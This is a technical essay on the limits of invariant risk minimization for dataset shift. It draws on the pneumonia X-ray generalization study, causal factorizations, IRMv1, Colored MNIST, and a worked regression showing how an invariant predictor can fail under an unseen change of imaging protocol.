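# Limits of invariant risk minimization: why it does not identify the differences between environments that it protects against

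## Environments, causal mechanisms and dataset shift

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method of training a machine-learning model on datasets from several settings, such as different hospitals, so that the model relies only on relationships that hold in all of them. It is one response to dataset shift, in which the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from the data it was trained on. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled data, and its guarantees no longer hold once the distribution changes. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, object that a developer who uses IRM or a similar method does not learn how the training settings differed, and so does not know which changes the model can withstand. Judging this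 objection requires a few terms from the study of causation, most of which can be illustrated with a well-known failure in medical imaging.

### A pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The images included 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives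 1.

| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five comparisons between the hospitals a model was trained on and an outside hospital show a statistically significant loss in performance. Each single-hospital model did worse at the other large hospital, and the pooled model did worse in Indiana. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital models in Indiana, which contributed only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so they could easily miss a real loss.

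The pooled model's score of 0.931 is suspect, because the same model scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the single-hospital models. The higher score on the mixture probably comes from the difference in prevalence, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches 0.861 on the mixture. A network can easily apply such a rule, because the images reveal which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough without them. Another network separated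 Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. Only afterwards, when they looked through the images, did the researchers learn that the emergency department's X-rays were archived in inverted colours.

A network's ability to recognize the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model did so. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while holding the overall rate at 5%. With a rate of 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on patients from the two hospitals, but this gain did not extend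 to Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used image features that identify the hospital, although it does not show which features those were.

It also leaves open how else the hospitals differed, which Zech and colleagues give as their main limitation. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted a report as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospitals may have differed in equipment, patients and the meaning of the label at once.

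### From environments to mechanisms

Each of these hospitals is an environment, a setting whose data come from its own probability distribution. A time period can also be an environment. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier at a single institution scored an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran to January 2022. The drop in AUC shows that something changed but does not identify what.

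A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are the variables it affects directly or through others. For the pneumonia case, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria assume a deliberately simple graph with four variables. The hospital department has an arrow to pneumonia, since departments see different patients, and another to the style of the image (its orientation and colouring), since each department has its own equipment and protocols. Pneumonia and style both have arrows to the X-ray image. The department is a hidden variable, and it affects the other three whether or not the dataset records it.

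The graph fixes a way of taking the joint distribution of all the variables apart. In the version that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on its parents:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

In the pneumonia graph this becomes

P(department) × P(pneumonia | department) × P(style | department) × P(image | pneumonia, style)

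Probability theory permits many other factorizations of the same distribution, such as one that begins with P(image) and continues with P(pneumonia | image). In the causal factorization, each factor corresponds to a causal mechanism, the process in the world that generates a variable from its direct causes. For example, P(style | department) describes how a department takes its pictures. If the department buys new scanners, that factor changes and the other three can stay as they were. The formula requires every common cause of two variables to appear in the graph, so the graph includes the department even when nobody recorded it.

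In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) build on this modularity. They expect many mechanisms to behave alike across environments, so a model might have to adapt only a few of them to a new environment. This hypothesis can fail in a particular case. For example, the hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared may have differed in several mechanisms at once.

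### Mechanism shifts, and the relationships that survive them

A mechanism shift is any change in one factor P(V | parents of V) that leaves the graph the same. Two well-studied forms of dataset shift are special cases, and they show how much the direction of the arrows matters. Y denotes the target, which a model has to predict from the features X.

In label shift, Y causes X, and the mechanism that changes is P(Y). For example, a disease that causes symptoms may become more or less common while P(X | Y) stays the same. P(Y | X), which a classifier needs, still changes because it depends on both P(Y) and P(X | Y) through Bayes' rule. If a certain shadow appeared in 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without (invented figures), a patient with the shadow would have pneumonia with a probability of about 81% at Mount Sinai, where prevalence is 34.2%, and about 9% at NIH, where it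 is 1.2%.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. If X consists of causes of Y, and no hidden variable affects both, a shift in the mechanisms of X produces covariate shift, and a model of P(Y | X) remains correct. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that assuming covariate shift has causal content, although people often assume it without asking about causes. When the features include both causes and effects of Y, the assumption holds only if the environment does not act directly on the effects. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) argued that the direction of prediction decides which learning tasks are easy and which are hard. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many classifiers predict a cause from its effects. This is the unfavourable direction, and diagnosis from an X-ray is an example.

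The general rule follows from the factorization because P(Y | parents of Y) is one of the factors. New equipment, a different mix of patients or a new treatment policy may change any of the other factors, but this one stays the same as long as the mechanism of Y does. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves this for linear models. If Y is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise that is independent of them, interventions on variables other than Y change neither the weights nor the noise, so the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same. The proof needs the full set of parents. If one is left out, a change in its distribution can alter the relationship between Y and the remaining parents.

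Adding an effect of Y to the features brings a second mechanism into the prediction. If C is an effect whose only parent is Y, then

P(Y | parents of Y, C) ∝ P(Y | parents of Y) × P(C | Y)

and any shift in how Y produces C changes the left-hand side. The effect may still be very informative, and in a hospital where P(C | Y) is the same as before it improves the prediction. It is a liability only where that mechanism moves.

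Failures due to hidden common causes are harder to notice. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease risk. Aspirin use is therefore associated with lung cancer, but the association depends on the hospital's prescribing policy and is weaker where doctors give aspirin to few smokers.

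Dropping aspirin from the features does not solve the problem. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so how strongly pain predicts cancer depends on how many patients take aspirin, and on which ones. P(cancer | pain) therefore varies with the policy, even though the biology of pain is the same everywhere. Only the empty subset of the two features gives a prediction that stays the same under every policy, and that prediction is the base rate of the disease.

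A shift in the mechanism of Y is even worse, because no subset of features, not even Y's parents, can then be relied on to predict Y in the same way across environments. Mount Sinai's generous labelling is a plausible example. If two hospitals use "pneumonia" for different findings, the same patient can receive different labels, and better features will not remove the disagreement.

### Searching for invariance across environments

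If Y keeps the same relationship to its parents across environments, then searching for unchanging relationships might reveal the parents. This is the idea behind invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues built on their result. Using data from several environments, ICP tests every set of candidate variables, including the empty set, to see whether the conditional distribution of Y given that set is the same in all the environments. In the linear version, this means the same regression coefficients and the same spread of errors. ICP then reports the intersection of the sets that pass. If {age, smoking} and {smoking, cough} pass and no other set does, it reports smoking alone. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, the true set of parents passes with at least 95% probability. Whenever it passes, the intersection contains only parents,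 though it may well omit some of them. With a single environment nothing can vary, so the empty set passes and ICP reports no causes. Adding environments can enlarge the set of causes that is identifiable in principle, but cannot shrink it. The user must know that the environments did not disturb Y directly and that no hidden variable confounds Y with its causes, but need not know which variables the environments did disturb. Peters and colleagues count this as a main advantage of ICP, and IRM, which learns a representation instead of searching over sets, shares it.

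### Stable relative to what

Passing such a test establishes that a relationship is the same in the environments that supplied the data. Extending the claim to other environments requires specifying which ones. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) calls a distribution P(Y | features) stable for a given set of environments if it is identical in all of them. A causal graph can describe such a set compactly, as all the environments that share the graph and differ only in mechanisms the modeller has marked. A predictor's protected shifts are the mechanism shifts to which it is stable.

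The pneumonia graph shows how the definition works. Suppose that only the style mechanism, P(style | department), varies. If the dataset records the department, then

P(pneumonia | image, style, department) ∝ P(pneumonia | department) × P(image | pneumonia, style)

The style mechanism has dropped out, because for a known department it is the same number whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The prediction is stable. If the department is missing from the data, one has to sum over the possible departments:

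P(pneumonia | image, style) ∝ P(image | pneumonia, style) × Σ P(department) × P(pneumonia | department) × P(style | department)

The style mechanism is now inside the sum and linked to pneumonia through the department, so it does not cancel, and the prediction is unstable under the same shifts. The first predictor is not stable in general either, because it fails if P(pneumonia | department) also varies, as it would in an epidemic.

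Calling a predictor "invariant" is therefore incomplete without saying which changes between environments it is invariant to. Subbaswamy and Saria imagine training datasets from hospitals that used different X-ray equipment but the same imaging protocol. A predictor can be invariant across all of these datasets and still go wrong at a hospital that takes more of its X-rays from back to front. Data from the training environments can sometimes show that the equipment differed, but the training data alone cannot be used to determine whether the next hospital will have a different protocol.

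## The case for learning invariance from data alone

For most of the data that neural networks learn from, nobody has drawn the causal graph and marked the mechanisms that vary, which would make it easy to state the shifts a predictor is protected against. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from this problem. An image classifier takes in hundreds of thousands of correlated pixels, and it is reasonable to assume that pixels do not cause one another. The causes and effects are among the objects in the scene, which the dataset does not record as variables. ICP tests sets of recorded variables, so it has nothing sensible to test here, and its search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

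Their running example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can achieve low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. To list the possible shifts in advance, a developer would have had to think of the background, just as Zech and colleagues would have had to think of inverted colours in the emergency department's archive.

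Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand in pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The difference shows that the link between cows and green backgrounds varies. An algorithm can use this variation to discard the background, even if nobody has identified the background as a problem. Besides labelled data, it needs only a record of which environment (here, which country) each example came from.

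Common practice is to shuffle the data, which discards this record. For example, the handwritten digits collected by the US standards institute NIST came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the benchmark derived from them, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. This erased the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Developers can build some invariances into a model by hand, for example by training it on shifted or rotated copies of each image, but only for changes they have thought of. IRM is meant to find the invariances they have not thought of.

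### A regression with one reliable feature

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables:

X₁ = noise of variance s

Y = X₁ + noise of variance s

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero, and s differs between environments. X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The task is to predict Y as a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂.

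Each feature is an estimate of Y. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance s, and X₂ by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, which gives X₁ a weight of 1/(1+s) and X₂ a weight of s/(1+s).

| Environment | Weights on X₁ and X₂ together | Weight on X₂ alone | Weight on X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
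| s = 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.89 | 1 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in every environment, but it is less accurate than the rule that uses both features as long as X₂ behaves as before. At s = 4, its mean squared error is 4, compared with 0.8 for the rule that uses both. ERM therefore uses X₂, and gives it a weight of 15/16 when trained on equal amounts of data from the paper's two training environments, where s is 10 and 20. If a new environment fixes X₂ at one million, this rule predicts a value above 900,000 whatever Y is. The rule Y = X₁ is unaffected, and it is the only one whose worst-case risk stays finite when such environments are included.

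Other ways of using several environments do not find this rule. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimizing the highest error among the training environments amounts to minimizing a weighted average of their errors, and every such average favours X₂ when s is large. Domain adaptation looks for features that have the same distribution in all environments, but the distribution of X₁ changes with s. Even ICP fails, because its linear version requires the prediction errors to have the same spread in every environment, and the errors of the correct rule have variance s. IRM is less strict than ICP because it requires the best prediction from the chosen features to be the same in every environment but allows the noise around it to vary.

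### The objective

IRM divides the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input X into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" covers the last step of a regression too.) Rᵉ is the risk in environment e, meaning the expected error there. The objective is

minimize Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier w′ has a lower Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) than w.

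The sum in the first line is ordinary training error, and minimizing it favors useful features. The condition in the second line distinguishes IRM from ERM. It requires that a new classifier, trained on the same features with data from one environment alone, do no better in that environment than the shared classifier. The problem has two levels because checking the condition for a single Φ means solving a complete training problem in each environment.

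For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier outputs the expected value of Y given the features. A shared best classifier therefore exists exactly when

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in all training environments, for every feature value h that occurs in them.

In the regression, a representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies the condition, with w = 1 in every environment. A representation that keeps both features violates it, because the best weights are (0.5, 0.5) in one environment and (0.2, 0.8) in another. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the condition, because the best prediction is then zero in every environment, but the first line of the objective penalizes its large error.

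### The practical version and its price

Nobody can solve the two-level problem directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose an approximation that they call IRMv1. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single number w that multiplies this output and stays fixed at 1:

minimize Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ

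The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the error in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, then w = 1 is the best multiplier in all of them. The constant λ sets how heavily the method penalizes nonzero derivatives. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on invariance.

In the regression, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment jumps exactly at the solution that ignores X₂. This distance would make a poor penalty, because an optimizer could not approach that solution smoothly. The penalty also needs w to be fixed, because otherwise the optimizer could shrink Φ and enlarge w to match, driving the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions.

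The regression shows how the penalty works. With squared error, the derivative is zero when the average of prediction × (prediction − Y) is zero. For the rule aX₁ + bX₂ this average is

s × [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

With one environment, many choices of a and b make the expression zero. For it to be zero at two different values of s, both b² and the bracket must be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 always predicts zero and has the larger error, which leaves Y = X₁. Two environments are enough to find the true parent without any information about which feature is unreliable.

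In general, though, IRMv1 is a weaker test than the original condition. It detects only whether multiplying all predictions in an environment by the same factor would reduce the error there, so a predictor can pass even when each environment's error could be reduced by some other adjustment. Arjovsky and colleagues recognized this. They expected the error term to remove most such predictors but left open whether it would remove all of them.

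*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which IRMv1 can do worse than ERM in a new environment. Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One binary feature agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. A second agrees with Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The invariant rule ignores the second feature and predicts 0.8 or −0.8. IRMv1 approaches a different rule as λ grows. The sign of that rule's prediction depends only on the first feature, but the size depends on both, at about ±0.96 when the features agree and ±0.29 when they disagree. In a new environment where the second feature agrees with Y only 10% of the time, this rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant rule. More training data does not fix the problem, nor does adding any number of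 training environments in which the second feature agrees with Y more than 72% of the time.

This weakness comes from the approximation, since the full objective picks the right rule in this example. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) proposes an alternative that allows nonlinear classifiers. The method gives each environment its own classifier, predicts with their average, and adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the error in its environment. Under mild conditions, the points at which no single adjustment lowers that error correspond exactly to the invariant predictors. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and later works prove that the full objective can also fail.

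### Colored MNIST

The best-known evidence for IRM is a 2019 experiment on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled MNIST images 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Predicting the label from the digit alone is therefore at most 75% accurate. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

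| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The figures for the trained models are averages over ten runs. IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test environment. Its accuracy came close to that of the model trained without the colours, although nobody had specified colour as the unreliable feature. The invariance was not perfect, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples with very confident predictions.

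IRM achieved the 66.9% with some help from the test data. Kamath and colleagues point out that the 2019 experiment tried random settings for IRM and kept the model with the best minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. They repeated the experiment with squared error and random settings for both methods, and IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the IRMv1 model using only the training environments, as a developer would have to, it did worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

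The design is also favourable because the three environments differ only in one mechanism, P(colour | label). The training data therefore already contain the same kind of shift as the test, though a much milder one.

Arjovsky and colleagues also ran a larger version of the regression, with ten reliable and ten unreliable features and three training environments. They tried eight variants, some with a hidden common cause and some in which the model received only mixtures of the features. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP tended to reject most of the true causes.

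### From the training environments to all environments

Success in experiments does not explain why invariance across a few datasets should extend to environments that nobody has seen. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, is plain that no method can generalize to new distributions without assumptions about the task. IRM's assumptions enter through its definition of the set of all environments. Starting from one causal model of X and Y, the set contains every distribution that an intervention can produce, provided that

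- the causal graph still has no cycles,
- the expected value of Y given its parents is unchanged, and
- the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

This set is very large, because an intervention may replace the mechanism of any variable other than Y and even redraw the arrows between variables. The set also includes hypothetical environments, such as one in the 2019 paper where the Sun is switched off. It even includes some shifts in the mechanism of Y, because the noise around Y's expected value can grow or shrink without changing the best prediction.

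Over this set, Arjovsky and colleagues state, three properties coincide. A predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it uses only the parents of Y. The remaining question is when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across the whole set. Their theorem answers it for linear models of the form

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε

X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

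Z₁ stands for hidden factors with a fixed relationship to Y, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of them. Z₂ stands for all other factors, which may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way. The model's only input is X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, and some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X. This is a simple version of the problem with images, where the dataset contains pixels rather than the causal variables. The theorem is that if the training environments are diverse enough, a linear representation has a shared best classifier in all of them exactly when it gives an invariant predictor across all environments.

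The diversity condition, called linear general position, has two parts. Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation, that is, the number of independent features it retains. There must be more than d − r + d/r training environments. And for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

with one vector for each environment, must together span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly, each new environment has to rule out solutions that the others still allow. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 5 requires at least eight environments and one of rank 1 at least twenty. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic, since two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. They could not, however, formulate a similar condition for nonlinear models and prove that it usually holds, so the theorem does not cover the neural networks in their own experiment.

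Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear general position almost always holds: environments drawn at random from a continuous range violate it with probability zero. But real environments may not vary enough. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so treating the second half as another environment adds nothing. Even when the distributions differ, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors. Splitting a dataset by a recorded variable can create more diversity, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that an arbitrary split may introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance being sought.

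### Safety wherever the target's mechanism holds

If training finds the causes of Y, the resulting predictor can withstand large changes in the other variables. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers all environments that neither act on Y directly nor change the mechanism that produces Y from its parents. In a linear model, the causal weights minimize the worst-case squared error over these environments. This is because a predictor based on the parents is wrong only by the noise in Y, however far the other variables move, while environments in the set can make the error arbitrarily large for any predictor that gives weight to an effect of Y. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) similarly proves that predicting from an invariant set of features is optimal when an adversary chooses the new environment.

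The strongest promise of IRM is that a predictor that relies only on the causes of Y will withstand every shift except a change in how Y itself arises. Its developer therefore doesn't need a list of the shifts it can withstand. At a new hospital, the developer would only have to ask whether the disease still follows from its causes in the same way and whether the label still means the same thing.

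The promise depends on Y's causes being present in the input. In Colored MNIST they are, because the digit determines the label (apart from the random flips) and the label determines the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that much of image classification is similar. People label photographs based on what they see in the pixels, so P(Y | X) tends to be stable and ERM already has a good chance of success. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the search for invariance to be more useful for X-rays labelled by biopsy, where the tumour affects the image and P(Y | X) may well change between environments. But the promise does not cover these cases. A predictor built on effects of the disease can be invariant across the training hospitals while still relying on the mechanisms that produce those effects. The guarantee also requires, as ICP's does, that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

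### The case in 2026

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Lopez-Paz, who works at Meta and co-wrote the 2019 paper, argues that the sign of a statement's truth is its invariance across environments, not its probability under one distribution. If a training corpus repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a language model would learn to generate that claim. A person would reject it because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it. He presents the IRM objective as the formal version of this reasoning, and uses the X₁, X₂ regression to show that the rule with the lowest training error need not be the one that describes how Y arises.

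Lopez-Paz also proposes applying the idea after training. A user would ask a language model which perspectives might change the answer to a question, have it answer from each one, and keep only what the answers share. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should abstain. Lopez-Paz only sketches this method and reports no experiments. He notes that different perspectives within one model cannot reveal an error that appears throughout its training corpus.

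He answers the objection that a large enough dataset would make invariance unnecessary because it would show every correlation in every environment. He argues that the world keeps producing new environments, so models will always encounter some that the data lacked. He concedes that the evidence of IRM's superiority to ERM was limited. One reason he gives is that a label carries only a few bits of information, too little to determine which mechanism a model has learned.

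Lopez-Paz asks which environments a truth should be invariant across, and finds no general method for choosing them. He observes that in practice, people mostly choose them when they select and modify training data.

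## The objection that the protected shifts are never named

Lopez-Paz's question is which environments to include in training. After training, a developer faces a similar question about whether a particular hospital can use the invariant predictor. Subbaswamy and colleagues argue that how useful such a predictor is depends on knowing the set of shifts to which it is stable, because those shifts determine the new environments in which it is safe. At the end of their 2022 paper, they contrast IRM with methods based on causal graphs and argue that IRM does not give its users this knowledge.

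### Three claims against IRM

The objection is that IRM does not identify how the training environments differ, so its developers cannot say which mechanism shifts the predictor withstands or where it is safe to use. The objection is also that developers cannot require particular invariances, because the algorithm learns them from the data.

Arjovsky and colleagues do say which shifts IRM protects against, namely those in which Y keeps its relationship to its parents. But their promise applies to a predictor that uses only the parents of Y, and training may return a different one, depending on how the training environments varied. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the defenders' position as a proposition that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features, assuming "sufficient environment diversity". This assumption takes the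 place of a list of shifts. If it fails, the promise is false for the trained predictor, and the predictor's low and steady training error does not reveal the failure.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also give an example of why a developer might want to choose the invariances. A model trained on one hospital's records predicted whether patients would die within three years. For 68% of laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test was more predictive than its result. Ordering times depend on hospital policy and doctors' preferences, so a developer would want to keep the model from using them. But if the hospitals in the training data ordered tests on similar schedules, nothing in IRM would lead the model to discard ordering times.

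A developer may also want a model to respond to a shift. Subbaswamy and Saria consider a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from measurements such as bicarbonate in the blood. If hospitals treat their patients differently, the mechanism that determines bicarbonate levels also differs. Subbaswamy and Saria regard this as a clinically meaningful change that ought to affect the predictions. IRM has no setting for keeping one varying relationship and discarding another.

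### Who decides on the invariances

The objection goes back to the 2020 paper on I-SPEC, in which Subbaswamy and Saria directed it at all "dataset-driven" methods, including IRM and methods that search for invariant sets of features. They acknowledge that these methods protect by default against every shift they detect, but object that developers are not told which shifts those are. In their example, hospitals use different X-ray equipment but the same imaging protocol. The developers do not know that the predictor tolerates new equipment or that it fails under a new protocol, and they would discover the failure through misdiagnoses.

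The 2022 paper bases a classification on this contrast. It first separates reactive methods, which adjust a model using data from the environment where it will be deployed, from proactive methods, which have to produce a model before any such data exist. It then divides proactive methods into declarative and imperative ones.

With a declarative method, the user names the causal relationships that may shift, such as those involving the scanner's manufacturer, the orientation of the X-ray or the colour encoding. The method then searches for a predictor that is stable under those shifts. It may leave out features, model a hypothetical process in which the unstable relationship is absent, or train on altered copies of the data. The guarantee is explicit, but someone with enough expertise must name the likely problems.

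An imperative method, such as IRM, extracts an invariant predictor from the datasets of several environments alone, so it needs no expert. But to protect against the same three shifts, it would need data from many health centres that between them differed in manufacturer, orientation and colour encoding. Subbaswamy and colleagues class I-SPEC as declarative but call it a notable exception, because it learns candidate shifts from the datasets and lets the user choose among them.

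### An example with two markers

A small regression shows how an imperative method can go wrong while working as designed. Let Y be the severity of a patient's pneumonia on a numerical scale, and X a measured cause of it. Two marks on the image also depend on severity, because technicians X-ray the sickest patients in bed, in a different position and with portable machines:

X = noise

Y = X + noise

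O = Y + noise

M = k × Y + noise

The noise terms are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The orientation marker O follows the same rule in every training hospital. The equipment marker M has a multiple k that differs by hospital. Suppose there are three training hospitals, with k equal to 1, 2 and 3.

IRM can learn any representation, but the simplest ones select a subset of the recorded features. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that for these representations, IRM's condition under squared error reduces to having the same regression coefficients in every environment. Three features have only eight subsets to check.

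| Features | Best weights at k = 1, 2 and 3 | Same everywhere? | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes | 2 |
| X | 1 in all three | Yes | 1 |
| O | 0.67 in all three | Yes | 0.67 |
| X, O | (0.5, 0.5) in all three | Yes | 0.5 |
| M | 0.67; 0.44; 0.32 | No | varies |
| X, M | (0.5, 0.5); (0.2, 0.4); (0.1, 0.3) | No | varies |
| O, M | (0.40, 0.40); (0.18, 0.36); (0.10, 0.29) | No | varies |
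| X, O, M | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33); (0.17, 0.17, 0.33); (0.09, 0.09, 0.27) | No | varies |

Every set that contains the equipment marker fails, as it should. The other four pass, including two that contain the orientation marker, which is an effect of Y. Several sets normally pass. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that the full set of parents plus any variable that Y does not affect is always invariant. A set that contains an effect of Y can also pass unless the training environments disturb how Y produces that effect, and no training hospital disturbed the orientation marker.

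ICP would report the intersection of the four passing sets, which is empty. The developer learns nothing about the causes of Y from this result, but it does no harm. IRM instead selects the invariant predictor with the lowest error, which uses both X and O. That predictor is (X + O)/2, and its squared error is 0.5, half the error of X alone.

IRM chooses the same rule if it may use any weighted sum of the three features. IRMv1 drives the average of prediction × (prediction − Y) to zero in each hospital. If c is the weight on M, this average is a quadratic in k with leading term 2c²k². A quadratic that is zero at three different values of k is zero everywhere, so c must be zero. Of the rules that remain, (X + O)/2 has the lowest error.

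Now consider two new hospitals. One has equipment unlike any in the training data, with k = 10. The error there is still 0.5, because the prediction does not use M. The other has a new protocol that reverses the orientation rule, so that O = −Y + noise. The prediction error becomes

Y − (X − Y + noise in O)/2 = X + 1.5 × (noise in Y) − 0.5 × (noise in O)

which has a mean square of 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. This is seven times the error in training, and worse than ignoring the data and always predicting zero, which gives 2. X alone would still have an error of 1.

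A milder change of protocol does less damage. If O = mY + noise, the rule that uses O beats X alone as long as m lies between about 0.38 and 2.62. A developer who knew that protocols vary only within this range would have good reason to use the orientation marker. But the training data contain only m = 1, so they give no information about how much protocols vary.

### Identical data from two different worlds

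Suppose there are two worlds. In one, a law fixes the imaging protocol, so that O = Y + noise at every current and future hospital. In the other, hospitals choose their own protocols, and the three in the training data happened to choose the same one. Each training hospital's data have the same distribution in both worlds.

A method that receives only these data must therefore return the same predictor in both worlds, and that predictor cannot be the best one in both. Where the law fixes the protocol, (X + O)/2 has an error of 0.5 at every hospital, whatever its equipment, and no other rule has a lower worst-case risk. Where hospitals can adopt any protocol, every weighted sum that includes O has an unbounded worst-case risk, and X alone is best, with an error of 1.

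More patients from the same three hospitals would not help, and neither would a hundred more hospitals with the same protocol. The causal graph alone would not help either, because in both worlds X has an arrow to Y, and Y has arrows to O and M. The worlds differ only in whether the mechanism P(O | Y) can change. Lopez-Paz mentions an algorithm called XRM that discovers environments in the data. It may divide the data in ways nobody had thought of, but it cannot produce examples of a protocol that no hospital used.

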